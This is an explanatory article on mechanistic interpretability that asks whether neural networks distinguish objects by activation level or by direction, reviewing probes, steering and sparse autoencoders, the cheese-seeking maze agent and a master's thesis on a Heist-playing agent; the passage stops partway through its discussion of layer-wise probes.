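# How neural networks encode object identity: activation magnitude versus direction

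## What it means for strength or direction to identify an object

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output through many simple calculations arranged in stages called layers. Each layer takes in one list of numbers and produces another, and these numbers are the network's activations. To compute a typical activation, the network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A common choice is the rectifier, relu(x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases. Nobody decides beforehand what any single activation will represent, so researchers have to measure and alter a trained network's activations to learn how it represents something. This work is called mechanistic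 interpretability.

Most networks that process images contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter, a patch of weights, at every position of the image. The outputs of one filter form a map called a channel. A channel's activation level is its signed value at one position, or the mean of its values over all positions. In a language model, the nearest counterpart to a channel is a neuron, which is one entry in the list of activations the model computes for each word or part of a word.

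Suppose a game-playing network has to treat a blue key differently from a gem. Its activations must differ between the two, and that difference encodes object identity, meaning which object is present or pursued, as opposed to where it is or how far the task has progressed. One channel might respond to keys and another to gems, or the same channels might respond to both, but more strongly to one. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a post based on a master's thesis, reports that an agent trained on the maze game Heist works the second way, with shared channels that activate at different levels for different objects. Whether that is a real alternative to the first possibility depends on what "strength" and "direction" mean, and people use both words loosely.

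### The usual view: features as directions

A layer's activations form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per channel. The vector's length is its Euclidean distance from zero. Its direction is the vector divided by its length, which leaves only how strongly the channels respond relative to one another.

Most work in the field assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it the form that later authors adopted. A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a curve" or "is about royalty". Each feature i has a fixed direction Wᵢ, and when several features are present in amounts x₁, x₂, ..., the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ... A familiar example is that the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". A neuron that responds to one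 property is a special case where the feature's direction lies along a single axis.

There is a good mechanical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. The next layer begins by computing weighted sums, and a weighted sum measures how much of a given direction a vector contains, so the layer can read a feature with its own direction in one step. Elhage and colleagues allow that a network could store information in some other format and recover it over several layers, but they suspect this would usually be inefficient.

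Single neurons are often hard to interpret because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. A space with many axes has far more nearly perpendicular directions than axes, so the network can give each feature its own direction, with some interference between features. This is called superposition, and it makes many neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

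Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 149 new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2024 and 447 in 2025, and they criticize many of them for assuming the hypothesis without testing it. They distinguish a strong form, in which all features have linear directions, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong form has counterexamples. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which needs two dimensions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks that store the items of a sequence at different scales. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows any particular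 feature to be an exception. Lee and colleagues prefer claims about one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that a linear representation requires features to combine by addition and intensity to work by scaling, but that a feature can occupy more than one dimension. Scaling therefore changes only how strongly something is represented, and a different meaning requires a different direction. A network that represented the key as an activation of 2 and the gem as an activation of 5 in the same channel would break this rule, because scaling up the key's activation would turn it into the gem's.

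### Three quantities called magnitude

The word "magnitude" covers at least three quantities, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the others.

The first is the signed activation level of a single channel. This is what the Heist author means.

The second is the amount of a fixed direction in the activation vector, the xᵢ in the sum above. It is computed by multiplying each component of a direction of length one by the matching activation and adding up the products. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on continual learning, calls the direction a "feature vector" and the amount a "feature activation". So even on the usual view, strength carries information about how much of a feature is present. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish between properties and entities when interpreting this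 amount. For a property that comes in degrees, such as redness, the amount may track how red the thing is. Being the Golden Gate Bridge does not come in degrees, so for entities they take the amount to reflect how strongly the model represents the input as being about that entity.

The third is the length of the whole vector, which is never negative and combines contributions from every channel. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) uses "magnitude" in this sense and proposes that length and direction have partly different functions in some language models.

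A layer with only two channels is enough to pull these apart. Put four objects in it:

| Activations | Level of channel 1 | Amount along the diagonal | Vector length | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 | (0.71, 0.71) |

The objects at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length and differ only in direction, while those at (1, 1) and (2, 2) have the same direction and differ only in length. The level of channel 1 differs within both pairs, so a researcher who plotted only that channel would see a strength difference each time, even though only direction distinguishes the objects in the first pair.

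Negative values also create ambiguity, because a higher activation can have a smaller magnitude. If a single channel goes from −10 to −1, its activation rises but its magnitude falls from 10 to 1. This can happen wherever no rectifier has yet been applied.

A single channel has no direction beyond its sign, because dividing a number by its own size leaves only +1 or −1. The question of whether level or direction identifies an object therefore arises only across channels. The sign also depends on where zero is. Two objects at levels 2 and 8 are both positive, but the next layer can subtract 5 through its bias, which moves them to −3 and +3, in opposite directions. A level code and a direction code for two objects on one channel therefore differ only by a constant. Direction can't distinguish three objects on one channel, because a line has only two directions from any zero point.

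### Reading three objects from one channel

A channel's activation might be 2 for a key, 5 for a gem and 8 for a lock. Can any later part of the network use that value to tell the three objects apart?

A linear probe can distinguish a key, a gem and a lock by the level of one channel. The probe is a linear classifier that researchers train, separately from the network, to predict some property from the activations. It computes a score for each possible answer, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and picks the answer with the highest score. If x is the channel's level, the scores could be 0 for the key, x − 3.5 for the gem and 2x − 10 for the lock. A softmax function usually turns the scores into probabilities, which does not change the probe's answer.

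| Object | Level x | Key: 0 | Gem: x − 3.5 | Lock: 2x − 10 | relu(x − 3) − 2relu(x − 5) + relu(x − 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Gem | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Lock | 8 | 0 | 4.5 | 6 | 0 |

The correct score is the highest in every row. This is possible because the probe compares scores that are straight lines in x with different slopes. A different line is highest in each range of x, and the highest line changes at x = 3.5 and x = 6.5.

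A single linear unit inside the network can't give a higher output for the gem than for both of the other objects. Its output is wx + b, so its output at level 5 is exactly the average of its outputs at 2 and 8. Adding a rectifier after it does not help, because the output still only rises or only falls as x grows.

The last column shows a sum of three rectified terms that responds to the gem alone. The first term, relu(x − 3), makes the sum rise from 3, the second bends it downward at 5, and the third flattens it at 7. One layer can compute the three terms and the next can add them, so an ordinary network can use this kind of code. Beckmann and Queloz make the same point more generally, describing non-linear functions as cutting a feature's direction into separate regions. A level code takes more computation than a direction code, from which a single unit can read each object, and this is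 a reason to expect level codes less often but not to rule them out.

High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show which of the two codes a network uses. A probe would score 100% whether the objects shared the single channel above or each had its own. The single channel counts as a linear representation of identity under the formal definition that Lee and colleagues propose, because some linear classifier gets the answer right, but it doesn't under Olah's. The Heist probes identify the current target with over 96% accuracy in several layers, which shows that the information is there but not how it is encoded.

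A more informative variant divides every activation vector by its length before training the probe. Objects at (1, 1) and (2, 2) then have identical vectors, so the probe can distinguish them only at chance, while objects at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unaffected.

Channels that respond to every object can still form a direction code together, which complicates any finding about shared channels. Suppose the first channel still responds to the three objects at levels 2, 5 and 8, and a second responds to them at 4, 6 and 4. Neither channel is specific to one object, yet the points (2, 4), (5, 6) and (8, 4) lie in three different directions, and a single linear unit can pick out the gem by checking whether channel 2 exceeds 5. Examining each channel separately would suggest only a magnitude code, but the next layer receives both channels together. To show that level alone identifies the objects, one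 would have to show that they stay roughly on one line through the space of all channels, or that the network relies on level when the proportions between channels stay fixed.

### Probes, interventions and autoencoders

A probe's results also depend on the labels it is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes distinguished white stones from black with only 62–75% accuracy but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. Moreover, a successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded. Testing whether the network uses that information to produce its output requires an intervention.

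Steering means changing a network's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. The usual method adds a vector, often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. A cruder method, the uniform offset, adds the same number to every activation in a layer. Clamping fixes chosen activations at a set value whatever the input. Beckmann and Queloz describe a well-known demonstration in which Anthropic's researchers clamped a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

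The experimenters found that feature with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, whose coefficients are called latents. An SAE typically has many more latents than the layer has neurons, and its training penalises it for using more than a few at once, in the hope that each will represent one thing. This format builds in the usual view that direction identifies an object. Objects that lie along one ray from zero need only one latent at several strengths, so an SAE that fails to give each object its own latent is consistent with a level code, but a badly fitted SAE would fail in the same way. The standard checks of SAE quality are also in doubt, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that in many settings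 common measures do not separate a trained language model from one with random weights.

All interventions risk putting the network into an off-distribution state, one that it does not produce on ordinary inputs. Even moderate values can do this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the point at the right-hand edge with the second coordinate of the point at the top edge gives a new point 1.41 from the centre. This point is outside the disc, although each of its coordinates is within the natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured three popular intervention methods on real models and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

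### Other explanations for a difference in level

Even if a channel's activation level differs reliably depending on which object is present, at least five things other than a magnitude code for identity could produce the difference.

An object's location can be confused with its identity. A channel may respond to where an object is, so if keys tend to be on the left of the maze and gems on the right, its activation level will differ between them. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, which studies an agent that looks for cheese, proposes that several channels halfway through the network depend mainly on the cheese's location. Researchers can control for location by swapping objects at one spot, then moving each object around.

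Task progress is harder to separate from object identity. In Heist, the agent has to collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one, before it reaches the gem. The next target therefore changes whenever the number of collected objects does, and a channel that only counted those objects would have a different activation for each target. Distinguishing a counter from an identity code requires game levels that break the usual order or hold progress fixed while the target changes.

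Activations can also differ between objects because of their appearance. A filter that weights red more than blue gives different outputs for a red key and a blue key before anything like object recognition has happened. Size has a similar effect on averages. If a channel has the value 4 wherever an object is and zero elsewhere, its mean over the map will be twice as high for a gem that covers twice as many positions as a key, although its value on the object itself is the same. Recolouring and resizing the objects would reveal both effects.

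Several features may also share the channel. If the key has the direction (1, 0.2) and the gem has (0.3, 1), channel 1 has level 1 for the key and 0.3 for the gem. These levels are by-products of two overlapping directions, which someone looking only at channel 1 would miss.

The last rival explanation, which concerns steering evidence, is that the intervention may cause the new behaviour by a route that the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which three rectified units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs of class A score 0.25 or 0.5, and those of class B score zero. Adding the difference between the two class averages to the class B activations raises their scores to 0.5 and 0.25. The new score of 0.5 comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input of either class. The effect disappears when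 the altered activations are moved to the nearest blend of natural class A activations. An experimenter who looked only at the scores would naturally but wrongly conclude that the added vector carries whatever makes an input an A.

Some departures from the natural distribution are harmless because, as Grant and colleagues point out, they cancel out entirely in the next layer's weighted sums. Still, if a channel never exceeds 10 in ordinary play and an agent heads for the gem when the channel is clamped at 40, the result may show only how the network responds to a value of 40. Shifts are better evidence if they keep both individual channels and combinations of channels within their natural range.

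## The single-goal maze agent: channels that signal where the cheese is

The Heist research extends earlier experiments by Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues (2023). In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, they studied an agent whose only goal object was a piece of cheese. They could often send the agent somewhere else by editing the channels that track where the cheese is.

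Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to increase the reward it receives. At each step the network receives a 64 × 64 colour picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions (moving in each of the four directions or standing still). The network has 3.5 million parameters (weights and biases), 15 convolutional layers and no memory of earlier steps. It trained on 100,000 randomly generated mazes from Procgen, a set of simple video games for testing agents, and received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares.

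During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 block of squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. In that model, the agent goes for the cheese more often when the cheese is close to the decision square and close to the corner. The agent's tendency to head for the corner also interferes with attempts to steer it elsewhere, which affects most of the results below.

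### Moving the peak in channel 55

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers looked through these maps and found 11 channels whose positive values appear at the cheese's location and move with it. In channel 55, the activation is usually about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere.

The map therefore encodes the cheese's location by which entry is high, not by how high it is. Suppose one position has the value 0.6 and the other 255 have −0.2. The mean over the map is −0.197 wherever the peak is, so a researcher who recorded only channel means, as in the Heist comparison of objects, could not tell where the cheese is. Moving the peak changes the direction of the vector of all 32,768 activations but leaves its length almost the same.

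To test whether the agent uses this peak, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They chose +5.5 by trying different values on one maze. It is about nine times the natural peak, so this result alone is open to the objection that the edit pushes the network off-distribution. They also replaced the whole map with an artificial one that had 5.6 at the target and −0.2 everywhere else. This worked about as well, which suggests that the exact pattern of negative values matters little.

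The researchers measured success with a score they call the normalized path probability. If the shortest path to the target takes t steps, and the network gives the right action at each step the probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., pₜ, then the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₜ)^(1/t)

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which makes long and short paths comparable. The edit to channel 55 had an average score of 0.647 in 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, using each reachable square in turn as the target. Setting one activation in each of the 11 cheese channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695.

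These scores don't measure how often the agent arrived. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of taking all ten steps without any other action in between, and 0.695 means 2.6%. The chance of eventually arriving is higher, because the agent can still get there after pausing or turning back.

The edit to 11 channels works slightly better than the single-channel edit, even though its 11 values of 1.0 form a vector of length 3.3, compared with 5.5 for the single value. The researchers had tuned the size of both edits, so spreading the change across channels seems to help in a way that increasing the value in one channel doesn't.

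Success depends heavily on where the target is. When the edit set seven of the channels to +2.3, the score was about 0.9 for targets on the path from the start to the top-right corner. It fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off that path and levelled off at about 0.2 farther away. The unedited agent also scores low on these distant squares, and the edit raised the average score at every distance. In the comments on the original forum version of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, guessed without calculating the rates that the edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner of the largest mazes and 14% for the bottom-right.

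Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

### Copying the cheese channels from another maze

The experiment that best tests whether the channels encode location rather than something else is resampling, which uses only activations the network produces itself. The researchers ran the network on a second maze, recorded the 11 cheese channels, and copied those activations into a run on the first maze. If the channels affect behaviour only by encoding where the cheese is, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, even though the walls are different. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved.

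| Channels copied | What the researchers measured | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different or random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | How often the most likely action at the decision square changed (200 mazes) | 11% | 40% |
| 11 cheese channels | Average change in action probabilities over the whole maze (30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | Average change in action probabilities over the whole maze (30 mazes) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

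The first row is good evidence that the channels encode the cheese's location. Both columns involve mixing activations from two mazes, which could disturb the agent by itself, yet the agent's choice changes nearly four times as often when the cheese is in a different place. The 11% shows that the channels also carry a little information about something else.

The whole-maze averages are less impressive, and the researchers acknowledged that they were weaker than expected. The cheese's location matters for the cheese channels and hardly at all for the random ones, as expected. But the cheese channels have a larger effect than the random ones even when the cheese is in the same place, which a pure location code would not predict. The researchers suspected they had picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour. They also noted that an average over every square can hide large changes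 at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

### Subtracting the cheese vector

The researchers also made a "cheese vector" for each maze. They placed the agent at its starting square, ran the network once with the cheese and once without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step the agent took.

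At the starting square, this just restores the activations for a maze without cheese. The effect is less obvious once the agent has moved, because the vector no longer matches its position. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. When the researchers added random numbers of similar size instead, the agent's movements became incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disrupt the network.

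Adding the vector had no effect on the probability that the agent went to the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only when the cheese was in the same place or within about two squares of it. Two squares of the maze are little more than one cell of the 16 × 16 map, so this tolerance may reflect how coarse the map is. Both results are evidence against the vector representing a general desire for cheese. If it did, adding it should make the agent seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze should work in any other.

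These results are consistent with the vector representing cheese at one particular location. Subtracting it removes that information from the later layers' input, while adding it gives them no new information. The fit isn't perfect, since in a few mazes the agent behaved differently after the subtraction than it did when the cheese was absent. The evidence on transfer also comes from individual mazes rather than a count over many.

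A commenter on the forum version asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation, when it could instead encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a place that normally contains cheese, and that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is would count as changing this motivation. Both descriptions treat the channel as encoding location.

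### A channel whose strength gives a heading

Channel strength does carry information later in the same network. An analysis posted in July 2023 examined the last convolutional layer, just before the network combines its maps into a choice of action. It used two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, plus rotations of both, for eight mazes in total. Channel 121's activations, summed over its whole map, came to 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the path led up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

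In random mazes with the cheese in its usual top-right block, a sum above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, this no longer held, but the agent still went up about 95% of the time if the sum at a decision square was above 30. High values of channel 121 therefore predict the direction the agent is about to take, whether or not it leads to the cheese.

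To check that channel 121 affects behaviour, the author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40% without the edit. Channel 121 is often close to zero in ordinary play, so this edit is less open to the objection that it takes the network outside its normal range of activations than setting channel 55 to +5.5.

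Other channels in the layer seem to work in a similar way. Channel 73 signals "right" the way channel 121 signals "up". Channel 21 is high for both "down" and "left", so its level can't distinguish them. According to the author's notes, high values in channel 80 seem to mean "left", and middle values may mean "down". That would be a level code, with one channel signaling different headings at different strengths. But the author marked the "down" reading with a question mark and confirmed only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes.

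None of these channels identifies an object, but they complicate the search for channels that do. A channel like 121 would respond at different levels to a key and a gem if the agent went up to reach one and right to reach the other. A fair comparison between objects therefore has to keep the route the same.

### Why one goal object is not enough

The maze agent can't show how a network encodes object identity, because the cheese is the only object it has to find. Channel 55 might respond specifically to cheese, to anything yellow, or to anything that isn't wall, floor or mouse, and all of these would give the results above. Colour is a serious possibility. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze to find out why such agents seem to follow an object's colour over its shape.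 They concluded that the agents detect the goal through one particular colour channel of the input image, and that which channel they use is arbitrary.

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* contrasts the dedicated cheese channels with the shared channels in Heist. The contrast is reasonable, but the cheese agent could not have had channels shared between goal objects, because its maze had only one goal object.

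Researchers can't always find a goal representation to edit, even in an agent with several goals. A later project tried to retarget an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million parameters. The researchers trained linear probes to predict which goal the agent was pursuing, then tried to steer it using the directions the probes had learned. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained directly on the agent's observations of the game, and steering did not make the agent pursue other goals.

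The researchers had more success by changing the weights. They trained copies of the agent to do one thing, such as hunting cows, then copied the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the specially trained copy at the new task. They took this as a sign that the agent has separate reflexes for particular goals, and no general goal signal in its activations that could be redirected to a new goal. Their failure to steer the agent does not rule out such a signal, because they tried only the directions their probes had found.

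## The Heist agent: the same channels at different levels for different objects

Heist gives an agent four kinds of object to pursue, so it allows the comparison that the cheese maze could not. The experiments come from a University of Cape Town master's thesis supervised by Jonathan Shock. Its author, probably Ben Sturgeon, summarised the findings on the forum LessWrong and published the full thesis and the code. Sturgeon's profile on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, describes a master's degree with Shock on interpreting reinforcement-learning models. The summary dates from November 2025 or later, because one of its illustrations comes from an image generator that Google released that month.

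The author claims that the agent uses the same channels for all four objects, and that the rest of the network selects which object to pursue based on the activation level of these channels. Some of the evidence comes from adding one number to a whole layer and setting regions of a map to zero, and the rest comes from comparing, probing and editing individual channels.

### The game and the network

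Heist, like the cheese maze, is part of Procgen. The player has to steal a gem that lies behind locks in a maze (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). Each lock is blue, green or red and opens only with the key of the same colour. The top-right corner of the screen shows the keys the player holds.

A level has up to three keys, and their order never changes. The full sequence is blue key, green key, red key, gem. *EnvGen* (2024), for example, notes that the player must open the blue lock before the green one. The keys differ only in colour, while the gem is yellow and has its own shape. Wall and background colours change between levels, as *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out, which makes a crude search for one colour less reliable.

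That paper also shows that Heist is hard to learn. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 29.6, and the paper's method raised this to 71.0. The thesis agent also learned with PPO, but it trained on unlimited new levels instead of the usual few hundred, for about 800 million steps. Its average reward reached 9.99, out of the 10 earned for stealing the gem. The author saved 60 versions of the network during training, and most of the results come from one of them.

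The network has five convolutional layers instead of the cheese agent's 15. It follows a design that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues made to be easier to interpret (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020). In their version, the first layer, 1a, has 16 channels, and the other four (2a, 2b, 3a and 4a) have 32 each. Pooling steps after layers 1a, 2b and 3a shrink the maps, so each map is 8 × 8 by layer 4a. A value near the middle of an 8 × 8 map depends on the whole 64 × 64 picture, because every layer widens the area that each value depends on. Three fully connected layers then turn the maps into a choice of action. The Heist author calls the convolutional layers conv1a, conv2a and so on, and the fully connected ones fc1 to fc3.

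Hilton and colleagues trained their network on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They found meaningful directions in layer 2b for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others. Most of these directions were each close to a single channel. The same design can therefore learn fairly specific channels for several objects, so if the Heist agent has none, its network's small size is unlikely to be the only reason.

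### Swapping the object at every step

To compare the objects, the author built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. The agent walked through it once. At every step, the author made four versions of the picture, with a blue key, a green key, a red key or a gem at the same spot, and recorded the network's activations for each. The author calls this a parallel rollout (a rollout is one run of the agent through a level). Averaging a channel over all positions of its map gives one number per picture, so each channel has four curves over the walk, one per object.

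In the plotted channels, the four curves rise and fall together at different heights. Each channel is active for every object, at a level that depends on which object is there.

The design deals well with two of the rival explanations. The object's location, the agent's position and the walls are the same in all four pictures, so they can't cause a difference between the curves. The route to the target is also the same, which avoids the problem found in the cheese agent, where channel 121's level depended on the direction the agent was about to move.

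As further evidence that the channels do the same job for each object, the author reports how strongly the curves correlate. For two curves x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²)

The correlation averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. The formula subtracts each curve's average and divides by its spread, so adding a constant to one curve, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the result. If the curve for the blue key is 1, 2, 4, 3, then green-key curves of 11, 12, 14, 13 and 3, 6, 12, 9 both have a correlation of exactly 1 with it. An identical curve does too, so the correlations would be just as high if the objects made no difference to the channel.

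The four curves share a time course, which isn't surprising because the four pictures contain the same walls and the same moving agent and differ only in one small object. A channel that followed the agent's movement and added 0.5 whenever a gem was visible would respond to only one of the four objects, yet its four curves would have a correlation of 1. Three of them would coincide and the fourth would run above them. The evidence that the objects share a channel is therefore the separation between all four curves. The plotted channels are the ones in which this separation is largest, so the plot can't show how many of the layer's 32 channels behave this way.

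Averaging over the map also mixes the strength of a response with the area it covers, so a gem could have a higher mean than a key just by affecting more positions. Reporting the value at the object's position and the number of positions that change would separate these two effects.

The post also doesn't specify at what point in the calculation the author read the activations. In Hilton and colleagues' design, a rectifier follows every convolution, and pooling follows every one except 2a. Neither step can output a negative number. The Heist channels often have negative means, so if the network keeps that design, the author must have read the activations before the rectifier. This matters because the next layer receives only what the rectifier lets through. If the activation at a position is −6 for the key and −2 for the gem, the rectifier outputs zero for both. The curves for the two objects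 would then be separate even though the next layer receives the same value at that position.

The plots also show each channel separately, so they can't show whether the shared channels identify an object by their proportions rather than their levels. The parallel rollouts contain the data to check this. At any step, each object is one point in a space with 32 axes, one for each channel's mean. Four points can spread out in at most three dimensions. If nearly all of the spread lies along one line, a single level distinguishes the objects. If two or three dimensions matter, the network could use a combination of channels to distinguish them, which plots of individual channels would miss.

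### Progress, colour and priority

In ordinary play, the agent collects objects in a fixed order, so the next target reveals how far the game has progressed. The parallel rollout rules out the simplest progress counter, a channel that only counts the remaining objects. If the maze contains only the swapped object, exactly one object is always left to collect, so such a channel would have the same level in all four pictures.

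A channel that gave each object its own weight in the count would pass this test. The table compares a hypothetical channel of that kind with a channel that represents only the next target.

| Objects in the maze | Level depends on the next target | Level is a sum over all objects present |
|---|---|---|
| Blue key | −4 | −4 |
| Green key | −3 | −3 |
| Red key | −2 | −2 |
| Gem | −1 | −1 |
| All four | −4 | −10 |
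| Green key, red key, gem | −3 | −6 |
| Red key, gem | −2 | −3 |

The two channels are identical in the first four rows, which correspond to the parallel rollout. In a full level, both start low and rise each time the agent collects something, as many of the real channels do. But the first represents which object the agent is pursuing, while the second represents how much is left to collect. One could tell them apart by keeping the blue key at the end of the arm and adding or removing the other objects elsewhere in the maze, which would change only the second channel.

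The corner of the screen needs a similar test. When a green key is the next target in a real game, the agent has usually collected a blue one, which appears in the corner. The post does not mention what the corner showed in the parallel rollouts. Hilton and colleagues found that the CoinRun feature for coins also responded to a marker in the top left of the screen that shows the player's speed. A Heist channel could likewise respond to both a key in the maze and keys in the corner, and its mean over the map would add the two responses together. Varying the corner and the object separately would show how much each contributes.

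Colour is the hardest rival explanation to rule out with the existing data, because the keys have the same shape and every comparison between two keys is also a comparison between two colours. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) dealt with a related problem in an agent that uses keys to open locks. The agent's network has an attention mechanism, which sets how much its calculation for one object draws on each other object. The calculation for each key drew on the lock it could open, but the key and lock had the same colour, so the network might have been matching colours. The researchers repeated the analysis with an arbitrary code for every object in place of its colour, and the calculation for each key still drew on the right lock.

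For Heist, the equivalent would be to train new agents on other orders, such as red, then blue, then green. If a channel's level depends on colour, the red key should keep roughly the same level relative to the other keys wherever it comes in the sequence. If the level depends on position in the sequence, whichever key now comes first should take the relative level of the key that originally came first. Channel numbers don't correspond across separately trained networks, so one would have to compare the pattern of levels within each network.

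One could also vary shape and colour independently, as Brown and Young (2026) did in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find objects in mazes, using every combination of three colours and four shapes, then put two objects in a new maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, however, found that their agents followed one colour channel of the image, so it isn't safe to assume which property an agent uses. Brown and Young measured behaviour, not activations, but the same kind of object set would work in the Heist maze, and a yellow key and a blue gem would be enough to start with.

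Their results also suggest a rival that the fixed order of Heist makes easy to overlook. They gave each object a single score s for each agent, and modelled the probability that the agent prefers object A to object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. So one number per object can predict much of what an agent will do. That number may not be held in a single channel, but if it is, the channel's level represents the object's priority, and two different objects with equal priority would have the same level. In Heist, every object has its own place in the collection order, so priority and identity always change together. A game with two keys that the agent could collect in either order would separate them.

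### What the probes find in each layer

The author trained linear probes on each layer to predict two things, the current target and the direction in which the agent should move. (The second of these is a direction in the maze and has nothing to do with the direction of an activation vector.)

| Layer | Direction of movement | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
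| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

The author interprets this as two stages, with the convolutional layers identifying the goal and the fully connected layers planning the movement. The first stage is well supported, because information about the target is easy to read from conv2a to conv4a and gets harder to read afterwards. The evidence for the second stage is less clear, because the probes predict movement about as well from conv3a as from fc1, and worse from conv4a than from either. High accuracy in the middle layers also doesn't distinguish a level code from a direction code, since a linear probe can read both.

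The first row is odd because the whole of conv1a gives only 20%, yet the author found that several of its channels are over 90% accurate individually: five for blue keys, five for red keys and three for the gem. The author's explanation is that conv1a builds these signals in completely separate channels, and conv2a then combines them into something a linear probe can read.

That can't be the full explanation, because a linear probe on the whole layer can use any single channel and ignore the rest. Suppose three channels detect the blue key, the red key and the gem, and each is wrong in at most 10% of the pictures. Then all three are right in at least 70% of the pictures. If each detector's score is positive when it finds its object and negative otherwise, and the green key's score is always zero, the correct object has the highest score whenever all three detectors are right. A linear probe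 on the whole layer could therefore reach at least 70% accuracy.

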